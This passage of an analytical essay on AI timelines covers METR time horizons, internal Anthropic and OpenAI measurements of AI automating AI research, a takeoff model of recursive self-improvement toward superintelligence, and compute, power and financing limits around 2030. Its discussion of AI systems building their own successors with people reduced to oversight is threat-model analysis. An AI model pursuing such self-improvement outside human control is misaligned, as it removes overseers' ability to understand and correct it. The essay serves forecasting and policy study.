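Requiring greater reliability changes the arrival date more. In Barry's formula, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/b). For Claude Opus 4.6 it was a little over an hour, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings, or a year at the current rate and almost two at the old one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and flaws in individual tasks would matter much more. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability, so a stricter standard should postpone the date without changing the rate of growth.

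How reliable an AI must be to automate research depends on the task. An AI that fails half the time is still useful for making a program run faster, since a test can pick out the attempts that worked. But it would be a poor judge of whether a newly trained model is safe, because people might not discover a wrong answer until much later.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. They involve no other agents, seldom require a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these simplifications and a small, biased sample of human testers, the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

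Witkin is right that the level of a horizon doesn't carry over to ordinary jobs, and METR agrees. Its human testers, like new employees, needed longer than someone who already knows the project. METR also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. In one example from METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. But Witkin's conclusion is too sweeping, because METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, even though the horizons differed greatly.

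*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, also challenges the growth rate. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how often AI completes their employees' real tasks. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations based on METR's chart gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

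If that gap stayed the same size, it would add only about a year and a half to the dates at the 3.6-month rate. Naam argues that it is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the forecaster needs a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting point. The gap looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so the task length at roughly that success rate is around a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

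METR tried to make its November tests require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one test, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar results at Epoch AI, where none of six models met the standard expected of employees. Choosing which experiments to run is more like these tests than like fixing a program.

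### From long tasks to automated research

The formula gives a date for a given horizon, but nobody has established how long a horizon AI needs before it can run AI research. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticised readers who took the original study as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would come within five years. The article argued that the study provides little evidence about such AI.

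The time horizon a model needs to automate AI research depends heavily on how that research divides into parts. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them separately. If companies can split AI research into short pieces with checkable results, many copies of a model could do most of it without a work-month horizon. But if the research depends on months of connected decisions whose value becomes clear only at the end, even a work-year horizon on software tasks might not be enough.

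METR has tested models on a small but real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. Two produced real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 on each 1%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The two successful models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest. The experiment shows AI making modest progress on a question someone else had chosen, where the goal was fixed and easy to measure.

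Because the necessary horizon is unknown, it may be more informative to use the formula in reverse, to estimate what models could do by a given date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about 36,000 hours, or 18 work-years, at the start of 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it would be about 1,100 hours, or six and a half work-months. A forecaster who thinks automated research requires a horizon of several work-years should therefore expect it before 2030 only on the faster trend.

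## When AI research could run without people

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published internal measurements that show more directly than time horizons how much AI research their models can already do. AI researchers choose a problem, design experiments, write code, run the training and judge the results, which often suggest the next problem. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the coding and monitoring at both companies, but people still chose nearly all the problems.

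### Choosing problems

In September 2026, OpenAI sorted the work its coding agents had done since January by type. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. That share may understate what the agents could do, since researchers may prefer to choose the problems themselves.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind its latest models came from, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own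 but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly by comparing models' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research with those of experienced researchers. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model that picked unfashionable projects that later succeeded would score badly.

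### Designing experiments

In its own research sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found 129 cases in which a researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work before the wrong turn and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person chose the better next step. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

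The 64% overstates how well the model does against people, because Anthropic picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held across all research, the judge would prefer a model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of people's decisions had such room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

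Anthropic has also let agents design every experiment in a project. People chose the problem, which was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and decided how to score the answers. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

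*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI models with outside experts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing which web pages to train a language model on, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

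The main measure is a compute multiplier: the chip time an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

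The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. But models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, which would speed up a laboratory that is short of chips. This speed would help less if the next advance needed an idea that more efficient searching could not find.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so the study gives no reason to think people would have been more inventive under those conditions.

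The tasks were better defined than most research, because each came with a reliable score that the researcher could check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The study also didn't cover choosing which problem to work on.

### Writing code

People have handed over more of the coding to AI than any other part of AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

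Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

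With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test that depends less on opinion. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic's real training runs did not become 52 times faster. The test is more reliable for comparing models, and it shows a very large improvement at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

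### Running training and judging results

OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% by October. Over the same months, their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of the breakdown.

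| Type of work at OpenAI | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 80%, because Anthropic counts lines the agent wrote, even if an engineer corrected it along the way, while OpenAI counts tasks the agent finished without help. OpenAI's measure is better evidence of whether research could run without people. If a project had five successive tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time. It could do much better if tests exposed each failure and the agent could try again.

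OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they assigned harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

Judging results is harder to automate than the 58% for analysis might suggest, because a wrong conclusion can look like a finished task. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI need close supervision for this reason. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first repeated the same training run to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could mistake random variation for improvement.

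### Clark's forecast

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark estimates a 60% chance that AI will train its own successor by the end of 2028. He bases this on many benchmarks, admitting that each is flawed, and gives most weight to the fact that scores are rising on all of them together.

He argues first that AI can already do most of the engineering. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI systems did less well on PostTrainBench, which tests how well they can further train small models. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human researchers had built.

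His second argument is that AI research seldom needs a brilliant idea. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. An uncreative AI could therefore improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

Clark nevertheless thinks some creativity is necessary, so he gives only a 30% chance for 2027. Together, his figures imply that if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2027, there is about a 43% chance that it happens in 2028. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028 either, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix.

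The evidence on AI creativity has changed since Clark wrote. In one of his examples, mathematicians tried a Google model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. OpenAI's recent results in mathematics weaken his main reason for expecting 2028 rather than 2027, though he also suspected that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

### The AI Futures Project's model

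Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has turned judgements like these into a simulation. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) follows a leading AI company whose inputs are computing power, human and AI coders, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Two equations connect them:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

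growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and it depends on coding labour and computing power. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

More efficient software produces a more capable AI with better taste, which makes the next round of research more effective. Suppose that taste doubles m times each time software efficiency doubles, with everything else fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to (software efficiency)^(m − β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The project calls this a taste-only singularity, because better taste is enough to keep it going.

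For example, if m is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took six months, the equations imply infinitely many doublings in just under four years, so the process would run into physical limits before then. If m is smaller than β, progress slows unless the company adds chips or labour.

The simulation reports when AI reaches several milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
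|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste and automate AI research fully |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual work |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all intellectual work |

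The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closest to the capability behind Kaplan's decision. An Automated Coder would still leave people choosing the experiments.

The original version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. During 2026 the project added other methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That agrees with AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

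What happens after that is much less certain. In December 2025, the simulation, using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland's own estimates, which allow for things the model leaves out, were 30% and 60%. In some runs the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

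The results depend heavily on how fast taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of that rate with their own measurement and changed nothing else, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

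The modellers say only some of their settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model is most useful for finding which guesses matter. After METR published new findings from inside Anthropic in November, the project moved its dates earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagreed with the new forecast and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

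### What could slow the loop

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to three times, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code and its researchers thought they were producing four times as much, yet the pace of progress only about doubled. The three figures use different baselines, but Amdahl's law predicts a gap of this kind.

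Amdahl's law comes from computing, and says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

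Critics who think research taste will stay with people can use this law to argue that AI will remain an assistant. Anthropic concedes that current training methods may never produce the judgement to choose good problems. But it argues that setting direction is less than 10% of the work, so automating the rest would still speed up research enormously. If people kept 5% of the work, research could speed up at most twentyfold. However, people's share may grow as AI produces more for them to check. Anthropic has found that human code review is already a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

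Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. TasteVal supports this for designing experiments, but there is still little evidence of it for choosing problems.

Computing power could hold research back even if AI did all the thinking, because experiments need chips. The AI Futures model accounts for this by limiting how far extra coders can make up for a shortage of chips. The size of that limit is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% range is that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by between two and about 200 times. Better research taste loosens the limit, since a researcher who picks experiments twice as well makes the same progress with half the chip time. However, TasteVal measured experiments run one after another on a single chip, while large laboratories run many at once.

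Diminishing returns are the deepest objection, because they could stop the acceleration even in a fully automated laboratory. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. They calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

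They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would have to wait for people to improve the other process.

Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurement of taste to this calculation. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating the last third of the work could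 therefore matter more than automating the first two-thirds. Because the result depends on how much of the spending goes to people, keeping a small team to inspect the AI's work would not by itself prevent an acceleration.

METR reported seeing no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against both objections, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the most relevant part, so outsiders can't check it.

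### Why so much depends on this capability

An AI that can break into computers or help design a pathogen is dangerous in a particular field, where governments can prepare defences, but an AI that can do AI research could bring forward many other capabilities at once. Laws and treaties would still take as long to prepare, so the deadlines for several decisions could move earlier together. People would also know less about the new systems because they would have played little part in building them.

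Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ mainly in how much of the research people still do. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good judgement requires a new kind of model or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it would give governments the most time to adapt. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is where things are probably heading, and expects that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. The pace would then depend on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Kaplan's decision is whether to go from the second future to the third.

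Even the third would not speed everything up equally. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, but more slowly at most other work. In that case, automated research would arrive well before many of the abilities that people expect to follow it. Hacking would probably improve quickly too, because a program can easily check whether a break-in has worked.

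## Why many of the arguments end around 2030

The trends above can continue only while companies keep multiplying their chips, electricity, money and staff. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that these inputs can't keep growing at the same rate much beyond 2030. Either AI becomes good enough by around then to help sustain its own progress, or progress slows.

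Todd starts from the growth in computing power used to train leading models, which had been about fourfold a year. Each year, researchers also needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to get the same performance. Together, these gave a twelvefold annual rise in effective computing power, which accounts for both hardware and efficiency. Effective computing power rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and Todd expected another rise of that size by around 2028. A further rise of that size would need more money, electricity and chips than the industry could get on the same schedule, so he expected growth to slow at some point between 2028 and 2032.

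Todd gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though he said his estimate could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day. His preferred test is whether AI can contribute meaningfully to AI research. AI had arguably passed that test by late 2026, when it was writing most of Anthropic's code. Todd's odds don't apply to Kaplan's decision, which concerns research done without people, a much harder standard to meet.

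### How far each input can grow

The most detailed study of the limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
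|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Steps that must run one after another | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit, and chips would be the second.

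On the current trend, the largest training runs would reach that size at about the same time. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP after 3.7 years, in spring 2029. At fourfold growth, they would reach it in late 2029. This is the best support for a date near 2030, although the wide ranges in the table could move the date by a year or more either way.

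Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power, when all US data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts. The estimate was based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training to cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving it at about 200 times that of Llama.

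OpenAI's growth shows how quickly this becomes impossible. Its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. If they kept tripling, they would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly as much as the whole United States generated on average in 2023. OpenAI forecasts only a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, which implies slower growth.

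The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If the two started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, and new factories for the most advanced chips take four to five years to build.

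Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, fourfold annual growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

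**Data.** Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that good human-written text will become scarce but that images, video and AI-generated data can make up for it. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, partly because current training in reasoning may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. In Epoch AI's worst case, data would limit training to 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is lower than the limit from electricity in its central estimate.

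**Researchers.** Todd argues that the supply of talented people will run out if the field must keep doubling every one to three years, though he doesn't say at what size. He notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At that rate, it would have more than 130,000 by the end of 2029. But Claude was also making over 90% of the contributions to the company's code, so the supply of researchers is probably the easiest of these limits to get around.

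### What a slowdown does to an arrival date

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect these limits to METR's time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. A company that buys chips more slowly therefore loses twice, because it trains smaller models and discovers fewer improvements. Since horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies:

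growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. In a model where efficiency also depends on the number of researchers, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The rule for doubling times follows directly:

new doubling time = old doubling time × log(old yearly growth) ÷ log(new yearly growth)

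If computing power goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, the doubling time becomes twice as long, because the logarithm of four is twice the logarithm of two. The table applies this to the 2,000-hour work-year threshold, starting from METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026.

| Growth in computing power | Doubling every 3.6 months at first | Doubling every 7 months at first |
|---|---|---|
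| Stays at fourfold a year | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Falls to twofold in January 2029 | October 2028 | January 2032 |
| Falls to twofold in November 2026 | August 2030 | February 2034 |

On the faster trend, a slowdown in 2029 would not change when models pass the threshold, because they pass it before the slowdown begins. On the slower trend, it would delay them by 18 months. A slowdown is more likely to delay higher thresholds. Even on the faster trend, it would delay a horizon of ten work-years by about nine months, from September 2029 to June 2030.

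Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They found that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Those dates already look late, because horizons have grown much faster since. Todd's illustration of a slowdown also overstates the delay. He writes that if yearly growth in computing power and efficiency fell from threefold to 50%, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. It would take about seven years if each grew by 50% a year, and close to 14 only if the two combined grew by 50%.

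The events of 2026 also count against strict proportionality. The doubling time for horizons fell from seven months to 3.6, which roughly doubled their growth rate. Under the model, annual growth in computing power should have risen from fourfold to about sixteenfold. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in spending on computing power at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Because chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, total growth in computing power is about four- to fivefold. Something else must have contributed to the faster growth in horizons. If it was a one-off gain from new training methods, the old relationship could return, and a shortage of chips would then matter as much as the model predicts.

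### Whether the money is running out

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cited nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, part of a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but required 8.5% on the unprotected debt, which is also repaid last.

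Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. In November it disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

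The $895 billion in commitments can pay for only a few more years of growth at the current rate, which fits Todd's argument. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If that kept quadrupling each year, the company would spend about $100 billion over the next 12 months, well above the $70 billion due, and would use up the entire $895 billion in early 2029. It would then be spending about $320 billion a quarter, more than the whole industry invests now.

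Investors became less confident during the autumn. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that by 25 November an index of chip shares had fallen more than 43% from its June record. Bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, were yielding almost 18%. CoreWeave is a riskier borrower than Anthropic with Broadcom's backing, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but lenders were clearly charging much more for some AI debt. Share prices are a noisier signal. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares, which fell 11% below their offer price on 25 November, were about 45% above it by 4 December.

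Revenue is better evidence, because companies have to repay the debt from it. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its target. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. At that rate it would more than quadruple in a year, enough to keep up with the company's spending on computing. OpenAI can't triple its spending for long on flat revenue unless investors cover the difference.

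Local opposition could also slow construction. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that possible pauses threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. When new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of it sets the trend back by less than five months. Pauses that continued year after year would cause a longer delay because they would reduce the growth rate.

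### Whether efficiency could replace computing power

If computing power grew only twofold a year instead of fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to maintain Todd's combined twelvefold annual growth. The current rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about two to 37.

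AI could make up some of the difference by choosing better experiments. Efficiency is also improving outside training. Epoch AI found that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only computing power limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of its original time-horizon study, METR expects limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, but also expects substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Horizons are now that long, so by that account the automation should be starting before the limits arrive.

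### Whether 2030 is a finding

Growth in computing power probably has to slow within a few years of 2030, but the exact year is partly a convention. Epoch AI chose 2030 as the end of its studies before it calculated anything, and found that growth could continue until then, not that it would stop there. Todd's window is five years wide. Other forecasts are close to his, including Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which predicted that a slowdown would begin in about four years. But the forecasters draw on many of the same figures for chips and spending, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

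Slowdowns can also come later than predicted. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off. Each tenfold increase in scale would add about a year, delaying a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's stock of computing power was then growing about 2.2-fold a year. By late 2026 its spending on computing was growing threefold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared at OpenAI.

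Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, even if growth in computing power slows. Companies that stopped increasing their spending would still add chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep training new models. Todd also expects a gradual slowdown, with the chance of reaching AGI declining each year.

A slowdown gives legislators more time to decide only if it starts before the capability arrives. On the seven-month trend, the 2029 slowdown delays the work-year time horizon from July 2030 to January 2032. If that horizon were enough to automate AI research, legislators who needed three years could start in January 2029 instead of July 2027. On the 3.6-month trend, AI would reach the horizon in October 2028, before the slowdown, so legislators would gain no time and would have needed to start in October 2025. Legislators can't know in advance which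 trend will hold, so planning around the extra 18 months would be risky.

Scarce computing power could also make Kaplan's decision harder. If companies can no longer make progress by adding more chips, better research would become their main way to stay ahead, and they would have a stronger reason to let AI do that research without waiting for people.

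## How far forecasts disagree, and how earlier dates turned out

Recent forecasts of when AI will match people at intellectual work run from 2027 to the end of the century. The forecasters disagree about the technology, and they have also answered different questions. Changes in wording have moved the answer by decades.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake. They published the results 21 months after the survey, in September 2026. They suspect that the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies,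 which now publish less at those venues.

More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this panel, AGI means commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

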